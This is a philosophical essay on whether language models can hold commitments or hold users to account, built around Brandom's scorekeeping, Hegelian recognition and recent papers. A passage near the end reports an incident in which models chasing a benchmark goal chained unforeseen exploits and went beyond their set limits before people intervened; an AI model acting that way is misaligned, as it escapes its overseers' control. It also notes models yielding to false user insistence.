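Here x is the user's prompt, y_w is the reply that people preferred, and y_l is the one they liked less. The reward model gives each reply a score, r_θ, and the function σ turns the difference between the scores into a number between 0 and 1. E is the average over many pairs. A pair contributes about 0.69 to the average if the two replies get equal scores, and about 0.13 if the preferred reply leads by 2 points. Training lowers this average, so the reward model learns to rank replies as people do. Suppose raters prefer one reply about the museum because the other contradicts itself, and prefer another because its rival is rude. Both preferences enter the formula in the same way, and nothing in it marks the first as a point about reasons.

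Yet a child who hears "No, that's orange" isn't told why either, and the villagers who beat intruders with sticks gave no explanations. A learner may be able to find the reasons only in the pattern of many corrections, and a program could find them there too. A program that learns to predict words may also learn to infer. The best way to predict the last word of "The museum closes on Mondays and tomorrow is Monday, so tomorrow it will be..." is to draw the conclusion. Arai and Tsugawa regard training on human preferences as part of what gives models a normative dimension. They also think Brandom's theory of meaning suits the models well, partly because it doesn't require settling first whether models have intentions.

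Sambrotta's stronger point is about the attitude of the person making the correction. Raters don't hold a model to the replies they rate, but parents hold a child to what she says, a little more each year, until she is answerable for most of it. In this respect Ana is more like a parent than the raters are. But a child carries the correction into her next conversation, whereas Ana's complaint usually has no effect after she closes the chat window, unless the developers later train on it.

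An actress who improvises the part of a museum guide only simulates the guide's assertions. She can answer any question about the vase, draw conclusions and admit a mistake in character, but if she says on stage that the vase is red and it is really orange, no one can hold her to what she said. She doesn't simulate the reasoning, though, because when her character concludes that a red vase doesn't belong with the white porcelain, the actress has to work that out herself. Inference is like arithmetic in this respect, since pretending to add and always getting the right answer is hard to distinguish from adding. Assertion is more like marriage, since actors don't become married by performing a wedding in a play.

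If this is correct, the objection that models only simulate speakers does little to undermine Simonelli's claim that they have concepts, but the objection could still be right about commitments. Brandom might not accept that a speaker can have concepts without commitments. He explains concepts in terms of commitments, so if everyone only ever spoke on stage, no one would have either. But models use words that people have already given meaning by making real claims, which is the easier of his two cases.

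*LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* and Sambrotta's commentary are also open to a charge of circularity. Sambrotta says that a model's apology is only simulated, because the model lacks the standing to make a real one. His evidence for this is the model's statistical training, but the example of the actress shows that a performance can include real reasoning, whatever its status. He is right that fluent output doesn't prove that a system has commitments, but this leaves open whether language models have them.

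### What a system shows by passing

Ben can easily deny that the parrot has commitments because it can't answer a few questions well. If a system can answer them well, he can still deny that it has commitments, but he needs a different reason.

Anandi Hattiangadi, a critic of Brandom's account of norms, and Anders Schoubye argue in *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* (2025) that language models' sentences have no meaning because the models lack the necessary intentions. They deny that relations between concepts could supply the meaning instead, so on their view the inferential role of "red" would not make a model's use of the word meaningful. They add that people can still get true beliefs and even knowledge from the sentences, which makes the sentences resemble a thermometer's readings. Reto Gubelmann argued in Zurich that only something that can set its own goals, and sometimes violate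 them, can take part in practices governed by norms. Hlobil argued there that an AI system can't genuinely follow norms unless its nature sets a standard of well-being for it, and he connected this with the fact that AI systems are not subject to punishment.

A parrot has a well-being. It can thrive or sicken, and a cruel owner can punish it. If Hlobil is right, commitment requires both a well-being, which a language model lacks, and a grasp of what follows from what, which the model comes much nearer to having than the parrot does. Neither then has commitments, but for different reasons, and calling a language model a parrot obscures this.

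Belshaw's *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"* takes its title from a phrase by the philosopher Pete Wolfendale, whose view falls between these positions. Unlike a parrot's squawks, a model's sentences serve as premises in people's reasoning, and when people challenge them, the model's replies bear on the challenge. This goes further than the second-class membership that Brandom granted to machines that only recognize and report things.

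Passing also makes Ana's questions to the model sensible in a way that the thermometer owner's question wasn't. When she asks why the museum is open on Mondays, she gets something that could be a reason, and she can check it and build on it. Ben could ask the model the same question, though, simply to get more information. The difference between Ana and Ben becomes clear when the model withdraws a claim. A model without memory of past conversations may reasonably apologize to Ana and then repeat the mistake to the next user, and a guide who did that wouldn't really have taken the claim back.

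## Does recognition have to be returned before it creates commitments?

One way to avoid attributing commitments to thermometers is to say that only something able to hold others responsible can be responsible itself. Brandom finds an argument for this in the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel (1770–1831). For Hegel, to *recognize* someone is to treat her as able to bear responsibility and exercise authority, and recognition is reciprocal when each party treats the other this way. Ana at least holds the model responsible, but on Brandom's reading of Hegel, this can't commit the model to anything unless the model also recognizes her.

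### From command to mutual recognition

*A Spirit of Trust* (Brandom, 2015) traces how people have explained where obligations come from. The oldest explanation is that subordinates have to obey their superiors' commands, and that who is superior to whom is a fact about the world. Medieval thinkers ranked everything from God through the orders of angels to kings, nobles and commoners, and then down to animals, plants and minerals. They believed that nobody's opinion could change anyone's place in this ranking.

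Early modern writers asked what gives a superior the right to command. Thomas Hobbes based God's right on his irresistible power to punish. John Locke added that God made us, and that a maker may lay down laws for what he makes. Samuel Pufendorf, a German jurist writing in 1672, thought that besides having power, the superior must have done the subordinate some great service or obtained his consent. The idea of consent was new because it made the ruler's status depend partly on the attitudes of the people he ruled. In 1706 Leibniz pointed out that if a ruler needs a right to command, he can't have acquired that right through a command, so at least one normative status must have some other source.

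For Kant, the person bound by a law is also the one who makes it. He followed Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who had defined freedom as obedience to a law one has laid down for oneself. On this view, threats can make a person comply, but they can't oblige her. Brandom (2019), in *Recollection and Recognition*, reads Kant as treating a rational being's power to bind herself as a kind of authority. Other people have a duty to respect this authority, but she has it whether or not they do.

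Even on Kant's view, a speaker doesn't control everything her claim commits her to. In an example from Brandom (2016), in *Panoramas of Mind and Meaning*, someone says that a coin is copper. She could have called it silver, but once she has called it copper, she is committed to its melting at 1084 °C and not at 1083, and to its not being an electrical insulator, even if she knows nothing about metals. On Brandom's reading, Hegel complained that Kant never explained how concepts get such definite consequences. Her own attitudes can't determine them, because then she could never be wrong about what she had committed herself to. Hegel's answer is that other people help to determine them, as metallurgists would by holding her to the melting point if the question came up.

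Responsibility needs two parties, one who takes it on and one who holds him to it, and so does authority. A man who announces in a museum's hall that he is the guide has claimed the authority to answer visitors' questions, but he doesn't have it unless other people accept him as the guide. Nor can the visitors give this authority to a passing electrician just by asking him about the vases, if he keeps telling them he has come to fix the lights.

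### The chess players and the master

Brandom gives the example of someone who wants to be a good chess player. She can choose whose judgement counts, whether that is anyone who knows how the pieces move, only strong club players, or only grandmasters. Once she has chosen, those people decide whether she is a good player, and they may decide that she isn't. A lower standard is easier to meet, but she values the approval less. If she relies only on her own opinion, she can no longer be wrong about how good she is, and calling herself good conveys no information.

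Ana therefore needs recognition from people she recognizes. If she admires the grandmasters and they have never heard of her, she is just a fan. If beginners admire her but she thinks they can't judge, their praise doesn't help her either.

Hegel's master is recognized by someone he does not recognize in return. In the best-known episode of the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), two people fight for recognition until one of them, afraid of dying, gives in and becomes the other's servant. The servant now acknowledges the master's authority. But the master treats the servant as a tool, and he doesn't think a tool can give anyone authority, so the acknowledgement he risked his life for is worth almost nothing to him. Brandom (2007) writes in *The structure of desire and recognition* that the master wants "authority without correlative responsibility".

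In his 2019 lectures, Brandom uses "Mastery" more broadly, for the idea that one person's attitude alone can create a status. He counts even Kant's view as Mastery, though in its most enlightened form, because on that view a person can bind herself without anyone else's help. The short argument that the model is committed because Ana takes it to be is also a form of Mastery. In *Heroism and Magnanimity*, Brandom warns that the word "institute" encourages this mistake by making it sound as if attitudes have total authority over statuses.

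Ana also behaves somewhat like a master. She demands reasons from the model and expects it to correct itself, but she probably doesn't think it can demand anything from her. Ben isn't a master in this sense, because he doesn't want a barometer to acknowledge him.

### The formal argument

Brandom supports Hegel's claim with a short proof. Let R(x, y) mean that x recognizes y, and assume two things about recognition:

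1. It is symmetric: if R(x, y), then R(y, x).
2. It is transitive, meaning that it carries over from one person to the next: if R(x, y) and R(y, z), then R(x, z).

Suppose that x recognizes y. By the first assumption (symmetry), y recognizes x. The second assumption (transitivity) holds for any x, y and z, including when z is x. So R(x, y) and R(y, x) imply R(x, x), which means that x recognizes herself.

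The proof requires x to recognize somebody. Brandom mentions this condition in a note and thinks he can leave it unstated. He holds that self-consciousness consists in recognizing oneself, so it is something people achieve together and not what he calls "a kind of inner glow".

Symmetry is just the requirement that others return recognition, but transitivity needs a defence. Brandom imagines an animal that sees another eat an unfamiliar fruit and stop being hungry, and becomes disposed to eat that fruit when hungry. It has treated the other as an authority on food, which Brandom calls *simple* recognition. Simple recognition need not be transitive, because the animal that ate the fruit may not treat anyone else as an authority.

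*Robust* recognition means recognizing someone as a recognizer, and so accepting her authority about whom to recognize. If Ana robustly recognizes a grandmaster and he recognizes a promising junior, she is committed to recognizing the junior too. Brandom shows that higher levels, such as recognizing someone as a robust recognizer, add nothing, because if recognition carries over one step, it carries over any number of steps.

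Let u be a user and m a model. The table shows what follows if recognition carries over but isn't always returned.

| Who recognizes whom | What follows |
|---|---|
| u recognizes m | Nothing further |
| u and m recognize each other | u recognizes u, and m recognizes m |
| u and Ben recognize each other, and u recognizes m | u recognizes u, Ben recognizes Ben, and Ben is committed to recognizing m |

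In the first row, transitivity doesn't apply because the model m recognizes no one. So nothing follows about whether the model recognizes itself or whether the user recognizes herself. Adding a million users would not change this, because they would all recognize m and m would still recognize none of them. The user in the third row recognizes herself only because of Ben.

The last entry in the table is awkward for Brandom. If Ana recognizes the model and Ben recognizes Ana, Ben is committed to recognizing the model, even though he thinks it is an instrument. By the same reasoning, anyone who recognized the woman with the thermometer would be committed to recognizing the thermometer. Brandom calls this authority "provisional and defeasible", so Ben can reject Ana's recognition if he has good reasons. But then he and Ana have to settle whether his reasons are good, and the proof doesn't help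 with that.

The proof also falls short of Hegel's claim, because it shows that returned recognition is enough for self-recognition, not that self-recognition requires it. A transitive relation can hold between each person and herself without being returned between any two people. For example, "is at least as tall as" is transitive, and everyone is at least as tall as herself, even if no two people in the room are the same height.

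To close the gap, we can add the premise that nobody begins by recognizing herself. Then x can come to recognize herself only through a chain of recognition that leads from her to others and back, and by transitivity x and everybody on the chain recognize each other. Brandom's reason for this premise is that a creature first treats a desire as having authority, and not just as an impulse, when the desire belongs to someone else, because an animal feels its own hunger but has to attribute hunger to others. This is a plausible account of how animals might have become selves, but it is much less clear that it applies to a language model, which has never been hungry.

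Even then, the proof would concern self-recognition, not commitment. In Brandom's account, Hegel also claims that only those who both recognize others and are recognized can have any normative status.

### Dennett's conditions

Daniel Dennett arrived at a two-way requirement by another route. His essay "Conditions of Personhood" (1976) examines six conditions that philosophers have proposed for being a person:

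1. Persons are rational.
2. We ascribe beliefs, desires and other mental states to them.
3. Whether something is a person depends partly on a stance that others take toward it.
4. It must be able to reciprocate that stance in some way.
5. It can communicate in words.
6. It is conscious in a special way, usually called self-consciousness.

Dennett thinks the first three conditions go together, because all of them come with taking the intentional stance. They are easy to meet, and he thinks the stance can be useful even with plants. Ana's attitude would help the model meet the third condition, since Dennett agrees that treating something as a person is part of what makes it one. But her attitude can't give the model the ability to reciprocate.

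Dennett thinks that a thing can reciprocate only if it has beliefs and desires about the beliefs and desires of others. He discusses a dog that wanted its owner's chair. It scratched at the front door, and when the owner got up to let it out, it ran back and jumped into the chair. The dog seems to have wanted its owner to believe that it needed to go out. But it may only have learned that scratching at the door gets people out of chairs, which wouldn't require any beliefs about what its owner believed.

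The order of the last three conditions also matters. Dennett draws on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of communication, in which a speaker intends the hearer to believe something partly because the hearer recognizes that intention. Communicating in words therefore requires the ability to reciprocate. Self-consciousness comes last because, in Dennett's view, a person who argues with herself or bribes herself treats herself much as she would treat someone else. This is close to Hegel's idea that people learn to recognize themselves through others.

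Language models are hard to place in Dennett's order because they produce fluent sentences, and he put verbal communication near the end, after reciprocity. Someone who accepts his order can conclude either that the models must be able to reciprocate, since they can talk, or that they aren't communicating in Grice's sense, however good their sentences are.

Dennett's requirement is weaker than Hegel's in one respect, since he requires only the ability to reciprocate, which a guide still has when asleep or ignoring Ana. It is also a requirement for being a person, and having commitments may take less. Dennett thinks the concept of a person sets an ideal that human beings only approximate, and he doesn't claim that something that met all six conditions would certainly be a person.

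### Does every commitment need two parties?

Hegel's requirement could apply to each commitment, so that the guide would owe Ana an explanation only if they recognized each other. Or it could apply only to membership in a practice. The guide would then have to belong to a practice whose members recognize one another, but could acquire commitments in whatever ways the practice allows.

Brandom's wording can be read as requiring returned recognition for each commitment or only for membership in the community. In *A Spirit of Trust*, he writes that a particular act of recognition creates a status only if the person recognized returns the recognition, which seems to apply to each commitment. But he also describes being a subject of commitments as a "metastatus", a status that makes other statuses possible, and says that reciprocal recognition creates it. In his course notes, he says that a whole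 community institutes normative statuses, with each member contributing, which fits the membership reading better.

The requirement that recognition be returned is implausible if it applies to each commitment. Suppose a slaveowner takes an enslaved man's savings in return for a promise to free him, then keeps the money and refuses to free him, saying that nobody can owe anything to a slave. If each commitment required mutual recognition, the slaveowner would owe the man nothing, because he never recognized him. Any debtor could likewise escape a debt by refusing to recognize the creditor.

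The slaveowner makes promises and holds other people to theirs, so he belongs to the practice and can't leave it whenever he owes something to someone he looks down on. This is a better argument than transitivity, which might help but commits him to recognizing the man only if he recognizes a neighbour who does.

If the requirement concerns membership, the model has to recognize somebody, or at least be able to, but not necessarily Ana. Infants and corporations look like counterexamples even to this version, since people treat both as having some normative standing.

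It is also unclear whether Brandom argues for the requirement or builds it into his definitions. In *A Spirit of Trust*, recognizing someone means taking her to be a subject of normative statuses, and therefore a subject and object of normative attitudes. By this definition, anyone who recognizes a thing that can't recognize others has made a mistake. But Ana could reply that she isn't recognizing the model in Brandom's sense, because she only holds it responsible for what it says and doesn't claim that it has any authority over her.

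The 2007 article doesn't answer her. In it, Brandom assumes that a creature recognizes others because it wants them to recognize it. If they do, the recognition is mutual, but that follows from the desire Brandom assumed. He attributes this assumption to Hegel, calls it "clear, if surprising", and sets aside the question of why it should be true.

The rules of scorekeeping offer a better argument. Suppose the guide says that the museum is open on Mondays and Ana objects that she found it locked last Monday. To respond properly, the guide has to decide whether she is entitled to her objection. Perhaps she went to the wrong door, or perhaps she is right and he should take his claim back. Either way, he is keeping score on her. If he withdrew his claims whenever anyone objected, or never withdrew them at all, he wouldn't be defending them. So being answerable for a claim seems to involve being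 able to judge a challenger's claims.

This is a reason to think that Ana can't hold the model responsible while denying that it has any view about what she is entitled to say. But it supports only the weaker kind of requirement. The guide must be able to keep score on his challengers. He doesn't have to keep score on Ana, and she doesn't have to think he has any authority over her.

### Does recognition confer a status or respond to one?

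A queen who dubs a man a knight gives him a new status, while a border guard who recognizes a passport as genuine accepts that it already was. In "Interpersonal Recognition: A Response to Value or a Precondition of Personhood?" (2002), the philosopher Arto Laitinen asked which of these is more like recognizing a person. His article is part of a debate among philosophers who draw on Hegel.

If recognition confers the status, people whom nobody recognizes don't have it. The man whose savings the slaveowner took could then complain only if somebody had already recognized him, even though the refusal to recognize him is part of his complaint. If recognition instead responds to a status he already has, his complaint makes sense, but recognition doesn't create the status. Kant takes this second view of respect, since he holds that a rational being has dignity before anyone respects it.

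Laitinen thinks there is truth in both answers. Recognition responds to features that people already have, but people also need to receive it to develop fully as persons. For example, when parents notice that a child can follow a simple reason, they begin to hold her to small promises, which helps her become someone who can keep larger ones.

A status can also be conferred for good reasons. In Brandom's example, a contract that a young man signs the day before his twenty-first birthday doesn't bind him, but one he signs the day after does. His body and mind need not have changed, only how others are prepared to treat him. But Brandom adds that the rule makes sense because older people are generally more likely to understand what they are taking on. A legislature that set the age at four would confer the status just as effectively, but it would be making a mistake.

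Laitinen and the philosopher Heikki Ikäheimo have distinguished three things that people call "recognition": identifying something as what it is, acknowledging a norm or reason as valid, and recognizing a person. Ana could identify the model's reply as the sentence that the museum is open on Mondays and acknowledge that it gives her a reason to go on Monday. Ben does both too, so neither shows that she recognizes the model in the third sense.

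In later work, Laitinen contrasts the idea that recognition is mutual with the idea that we should respond adequately to a thing's features. An adequate response doesn't require anything in return. A dog in pain deserves help even if it has never helped anybody. So if the model had feelings, Ana might owe it consideration even if it owed her none.

But Ana's aim is to get an explanation for what the model said about Mondays, not to be kind to it, and she is treating it as able to give one. If recognition responds to features, she is responding to this ability, and she is right or wrong about it before the model replies. If recognition confers a status, she has done her part by holding the model to its claim, but Hegel would say that the model must also recognize her in return.

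## Can today's language models hold anyone responsible in return?

Ana tells the model that her museum pass is valid for the rest of the month. A few messages later she asks where to renew it because it ran out yesterday. The model replies, "You said earlier that your pass was valid for the rest of the month. Which is right?" A museum guide keeping score on Ana would say much the same. If the model is also keeping score on her, it does at least part of what Hegel required of anyone who has commitments, and Ben has one less reason to compare it to a barometer.

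Several philosophers deny that today's models have the standing a guide would have to ask Ana such a question. They agree on little else, and some rely on premises that others reject.

### A position that no ability can earn

Fenoglio accepts that people and models communicate. He draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that the receiver completes a communication by understanding it, whatever happens in the sender. So the model's question about the pass is a communication once Ana understands it. But Fenoglio thinks that all the norms remain on her side, for three reasons. Only the human being checks whether a reply is correct. Only human beings answer for the consequences when somebody relies on it. And a reply counts for something only if a human being takes it up. An unread reply has no standing, and one that Ana reads and rejects counts as a rejected move because she has rejected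 it.

Fenoglio thinks a more capable model would change none of this. Ana would have fewer errors to catch, so it would be easier to forget that she is the one catching them. He calls his criterion for having a commitment "not behavioral but positional." Someone who undertakes a commitment has a place in a practice of mutual assessment, in which others can challenge and sanction her and she bears the consequences if they withdraw her entitlements. He supports this with Wittgenstein's argument about rules.

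Many positions work this way. A retired teacher may know more about the museum's vases than any of the guides, but she isn't a guide unless the museum appoints her.

Fenoglio also describes a position in a normative practice as "a standing conferred within human scorekeeping," so the model's appointment would have to come from there. But Ana is a human scorekeeper. If human scorekeeping confers standing, it is hard to see why hers confers none when she puts the claim about Mondays on the model's page.

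He could answer that Ana gives standing to sentences and not to the system that produces them. Much of what he writes fits this answer, since he says that the model supplies candidate utterances and people decide what they are worth. But Ana objects that *the model* contradicted itself, whereas sentences from two different leaflets can conflict without either leaflet contradicting itself. Her score therefore has an entry for the model as a speaker, and Fenoglio still has to explain why that entry has no effect.

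He could also answer that the entry is a mistake. He says that people who credit models with agency or understanding make a category mistake, meaning that they treat a thing as a kind of thing it can't be. But he can't show that Ana is mistaken just by saying that the model has no standing, because they disagree about whether attributions like hers could give it some. His better reason is that the practice requires *mutual* assessment, and the model assesses nobody. So it matters whether the model assesses Ana when it asks about her pass. Yet Fenoglio also holds that no behaviour could show that a system meets his criterion.

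A third answer is that conferring standing takes a whole practice or an institution, not a single user. Fenoglio leaves open whether "future institutional arrangements" could put artificial systems in the required position. His account rules out only that a machine "could cross the line from its own side." This is much weaker than claiming that the asymmetry is permanent, because people could still change the machine's status by treating it differently. The argument then depends on the premise that people do not now treat models as bearers of commitments in whatever way would count. Fenoglio calls his conditions structural and not empirical, but this premise is empirical, and Ana's behaviour is slight evidence against it.

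### What we would owe a cooperative speaker

Someone who doesn't think standing is a matter of position can look for something that models lack. In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) identifies this as a kind of respect. He starts from Paul Grice's view that people in a conversation normally cooperate, trying to say what the purpose of the exchange requires at that point. A cooperative speaker has what Almotahari calls *discursive respect*. She is disposed to give her partner's conversational goal its proper weight when deciding what to say, and to act accordingly. A guide with this attitude tries to get the opening hours right because Ana needs to know them.

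Almotahari argues that discursive respect must be reciprocated. When an undertaking needs both parties' cooperation to succeed, someone who accepts the other's cooperation and offers none in return is "mooching." He imagines asking a stranger at a railway station whether she needs help finding something. When she says yes and begins to explain, he replies that he was only curious and wishes her luck. He may have had a weak duty to help her before he spoke, but his question made it much stronger, because it began something they were doing together.

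Ana would owe a guide an apology if she walked away while he was answering her, but she owes the model nothing if she closes the browser tab while it is answering. Almotahari's case against the model is as follows.

1. If the model had discursive respect for Ana, she would owe it discursive respect in return.
2. She owes it nothing of the kind.
3. So the model has no discursive respect for her, and it can't speak cooperatively.
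4. Making an assertion requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
5. So the model can't make assertions.

Almotahari uses "assertion" to mean giving one's word in a way that lets someone else know what one knows. He allows that people can learn things from models, as they do from a reliable clock. The philosophers Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller have asked why an airport announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer makes it over the same loudspeaker. Almotahari replies that the passengers gain their knowledge in different ways, because the employee can be cooperative and the computer can't.

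The argument depends on its first step, which he supports by appealing to fairness. He allows that some conversations are exempt. An adult can show discursive respect to a very young child without being able to demand it back, because the adult is looking after the child and does most of the work in the conversation. But the child is excused because she can't do her share, and Ana could easily do hers, so the exemption doesn't show that Ana can leave without taking unfair advantage, even if the model does most of the work when they talk.

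It is less clear why Ana owes the model nothing. Almotahari suggests, as one possibility among many, that nobody can harm it in the relevant way. A person whom others brush aside may feel small or lose some confidence in who she is, and a language model can't suffer this. But the suggestion is hard to reconcile with his appeal to fairness. If Ana took twenty minutes of help from a guide too sure of himself to be made to feel small, then walked off while he was asking her a question, she would still have treated him unfairly. And if vulnerability does decide what Ana owes, the first step looks doubtful. A system might give her goals exactly the right weight and still have no claim on her, because nothing she did could hurt it. In that case, the fact that Ana may close the tab would show that the model can't be hurt, but it would leave open whether the model is cooperative.

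Some people do feel that they should be polite to chatbots. Almotahari compares them to players who dislike video games that reward cruelty to animals. The players know that a virtual dog isn't a dog, but the pretence affects their feelings outside the game. Ben could explain Ana's indignation about Mondays in the same way.

If Almotahari is right about what Ana owes, the model would have no grounds to complain about her closing the tab. But its question about her pass doesn't depend on her owing it consideration. She made two claims that can't both be true, and a stranger who overheard them could point this out even if she had no duty to keep talking to him.

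Almotahari draws a further conclusion that would also undermine the question about the pass. He follows the philosopher Michael Dummett, who compared truth to winning at chess. Someone who could sort final positions into wins and draws, but didn't know that players try to win, wouldn't understand what winning is. Almotahari thinks that understanding truth likewise involves knowing how to aim at it when making assertions. He argues that a speaker who doesn't respect her listeners doesn't know how to do this, just as a university department head who doesn't respect his colleagues doesn't know how to achieve the department's aims. If so, the model doesn't understand what is wrong with Ana's two claims.

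The comparison with the head of department is doubtful, because a cynic can be very good at running a department. A lawyer who is hostile to a witness can still see that two parts of her testimony conflict. Almotahari could reply that the lawyer learned what truth is by talking with people he did respect, which no model has done. But that is a claim about how anyone comes to understand truth, and the example of the closed tab doesn't support it.

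### When a chatbot seems to ask for a justification

Hegel's master demands acknowledgement from his servant and gives none in return. Ana is a little like the master when she expects explanations from a system to which she owes nothing. Other users may be more like the servant. In *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025) argue that people who treat chatbots as their equals fail to respect themselves.

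Their argument draws on the American philosopher Stephen Darwall. If a man is standing on your foot, you can demand that he get off without persuading him that the world would be better if he moved or that he ought to feel sorry for you. In making the demand, you claim authority over him, but you also treat him as able to recognize that authority and act on it. So demands of this kind make sense only between beings who can recognize one another. Someone who grants such authority to a thing that can't recognize her own authority makes herself its subordinate. Legend has it that the emperor Caligula wanted to make his horse Incitatus a consul. Senators who had to listen respectfully to the horse's advice would have humiliated themselves, because the horse could never have recognized their authority.

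Van der Rijt and colleagues discuss a helpdesk chatbot. When a customer asks for a human being, the chatbot says that it understands but asks why she doesn't try talking to it first. This may be just coaxing, but they point out that it can also sound like insisting on a justification, and then the chatbot is claiming a status that "it simply does not have." If the customer patiently explains why she wants a person, she behaves as though she owed the chatbot an explanation.

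This argument depends on the premise that current chatbots can't respond to moral reasons or have the attitudes that moral agents have. Van der Rijt and colleagues defend it mainly by describing how the systems work and by citing what they call the dominant view, that language models have no beliefs, no emotions and perhaps no psychology at all. Cappelen and Dever's claim that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent contradicts much of this, although showing that ChatGPT is a moral agent would take a further argument. Fenoglio doesn't need the premise, because he thinks a model's abilities make no difference to its standing. If van der Rijt and colleagues are right, its standing depends on those abilities, and a system that acquired the missing ones could make real demands.

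It is also odd to say that the chatbot claims a status. Van der Rijt and colleagues accept the usual view that something outside the moral community can't offend anybody's dignity, since it lacks the standing to do so. Such a thing would seem to lack the standing to usurp a status too. The fault would lie with the customer who defers to the chatbot, or with whoever put her in that situation. Van der Rijt and colleagues emphasize this kind of pressure, contrasting a person who whimsically thanks her toaster with an imagined company that makes its staff ask the cafeteria fridge nicely to keep their food fresh. Similarly, when a company uses a website form to ask a customer why she is cancelling, few people would say that the form, rather than the company, wants the reason.

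They don't object to using chatbots to look up a weather forecast, but they think a complaint is different, because someone who complains wants sincere acknowledgement of a wrong. By this standard, when Ana tells the model that it owes her an explanation, she credits it with moral abilities it lacks. She would do better to ask which of its claims is correct, as Ben would. But she can tell the model that her pass ran out yesterday without submitting to anyone, just as she can correct a date on a form.

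### Commitment without anyone's attitudes

Fenoglio, Almotahari, and van der Rijt and colleagues all think that standing depends on relations between participants. In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) defends a rival view, on which a system can have a commitment whatever anybody thinks of it. He argues that commitment requires only an ability he calls *meta-reflection*. A system has this ability if it keeps doing as well as it can towards a goal when its limitations change, switching to a new strategy when the old one is no longer the best available.

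A researcher can test for this ability without knowing what the system believes or wants. She chooses a goal, such as giving the museum's correct hours, and a situation in which to pursue it. She then changes one of the system's constraints, for example by giving it less time, filling its memory with irrelevant text, or misleading it. The system passes that part of the test if it still does as well as anything could under the new constraint.

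On this account, commitments come in degrees. Fleig-Goldstein describes three vegans: one who will eat meat if she is very hungry and nothing else is available, one who will eat it only if she is starving on a desert island, and one who would rather die. Let B(x, g) be the set of constraints under which x stops doing its best towards the goal g. Then x is more strongly committed to g than y is when B(x, g) is a proper subset of B(y, g). This means that every constraint that makes x stop also makes y stop, and at least one other constraint makes only y stop.

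| Model | What makes it give up the correct hours |
|---|---|
| P | A user who insists that they are wrong; a very long conversation |
| Q | A very long conversation |
| R | A user who claims to be the museum's director |

Q is more strongly committed than P. R can't be ranked against either of them, because neither its set nor theirs contains the other.

Fleig-Goldstein thinks that language models already have weak commitments of this kind. In his example, GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, often gave in when a user told it that 3 + 3 was 7, but its successor GPT-4 stuck to 6. He also describes a failure in which image generators were asked for a room with no elephant. They drew an elephant, apologized when the user pointed it out, and drew another one. These examples come from older systems and were not controlled tests, so they illustrate what he means better than they show how common such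 behavior is.

His argument depends on the premise that this kind of persistence is sufficient for commitment. So he would say that a smart toaster was committed to toasting bread if it went on toasting when someone unplugged it, fetched bread from the bread box when it ran out, and ordered more online when the box was empty too. He is even willing to say something similar of a stream that finds its way downhill round an obstacle. He adds that such weak commitments don't make anything a responsible agent. To be responsible, a system must have strong enough commitments to the norms that matter, and people must decide which of its failures to excuse.

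Persistence is neither necessary nor sufficient for a commitment in Brandom's sense. The recruit who took the queen's shilling and ran away at the first opportunity showed no persistence, but he was a deserter only if he was committed to serve. In July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed a security incident that occurred during an evaluation. As Fenoglio describes it, models pursuing a narrow benchmark goal combined exploits that nobody had foreseen and went beyond the limits set for them before people intervened. A system that gets round obstacles like this may come close to passing Fleig-Goldstein's test, but it doesn't follow that it has promised anyone anything.

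GPT-4's reply is more interesting as an example of how a speaker treats someone else. When a user says that 3 + 3 is 7, a scorekeeper has to decide whether the user is entitled to say so. GPT-3 was like a guide who withdraws his claim whenever a visitor objects. GPT-4 behaved as if it had judged the objection and rejected it. But a model that never gave way would respond the same way, and it would also keep telling Ana that the museum was open after she had found the door locked. A better sign of scorekeeping would be a model that gave way to Ana's report but not to a user who merely insisted.

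Fleig-Goldstein considers the objection that anyone with a commitment must also be prepared to own up to mistakes. He concedes that language models often do this badly. When a user catches a serious mistake, they may answer "That's an excellent observation," as though she had added a new point to a discussion. He doubts that more meta-reflection alone would fix this.

### Taking part without being answerable

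Leighton's distinction between being *responsive* to norms and *owning* them fits this kind of failure. A participant is responsive to norms if it keeps track of what has been said, adjusts, and repairs mistakes so that the conversation can continue. It owns norms if it treats its claims as commitments for which others can hold it accountable. Leighton thinks language models are responsive to norms but don't own them. The model that calls Ana's correction an excellent observation and then gives the right hours has repaired the conversation without taking responsibility for the error.

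Leighton works from existing theories of meaning rather than defending a new one. He thinks they share a common core, which includes coordination, inference and correction, and disagree about what to add to it. Followers of Grice add a speaker's intentions, for example, and others add causal links to the world. His premise is that the core is enough for taking part in linguistic practice, and that a theorist should add a requirement only if it helps to explain something. In his example, somebody absent-mindedly scribbles "It's raining" on a note without meaning to tell anyone anything, and a passer-by can still read it and plan accordingly.

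His distinction concerns how a model treats its own claims, but it also applies to how a model treats Ana's. A model could ask Ana about the conflict between her two claims about the pass because such questions usually get conversations back on track, or because it holds the conflict against her as something she has to put right. Its words would be the same in both cases. Owning a claim partly consists in treating it as a commitment, so Leighton needs a way to tell whether a model treats any claim as a commitment, whether its own or Ana's.

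Wolfendale, who thinks that models are in the game without strictly playing it, compares what they say to rumours. As Belshaw summarizes his view, a rumour comes out of many people's talk, so nobody in particular means it, but we can still interpret it, question it and trace it back. People can also talk meaningfully about things they haven't experienced, such as black holes, by relying on experts, and a model might likewise get some content from the human writing it was trained on. On this view, however, a model can't let a demand for reasons change what it thinks.

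The premise here is that people can make sense of words even when no author means anything by them. The comparison with rumours supports this well, since a rumour that the museum opens on Mondays can be true and can give Ana a reason to go there. But the comparison leaves out that a model can also produce questions about which of her own claims Ana stands by, which may be the closest it comes to playing the game.

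### What would count as holding a user to account?

Plenty of simple software detects contradictions. A hotel's booking page rejects a departure date earlier than the arrival date and makes the customer correct one of the dates before continuing, but nobody supposes that it holds her to her word.

Unlike the booking page, a scorekeeper keeps track of who made each claim. If Ana had written, "The website says that my pass is valid for the rest of the month, but it ran out yesterday," she would have reported the website's claim without making it, and she would have nothing to take back. A scorekeeper also holds Ana to what follows from her claims. If she says that the pass lasts a week from the first of the month, a scorekeeper should object when she plans to use it on the tenth. Once she withdraws a claim, a scorekeeper stops holding her to it. Researchers could vary a conversation in each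 of these ways and check whether a model objects in the same cases as a scorekeeper would.

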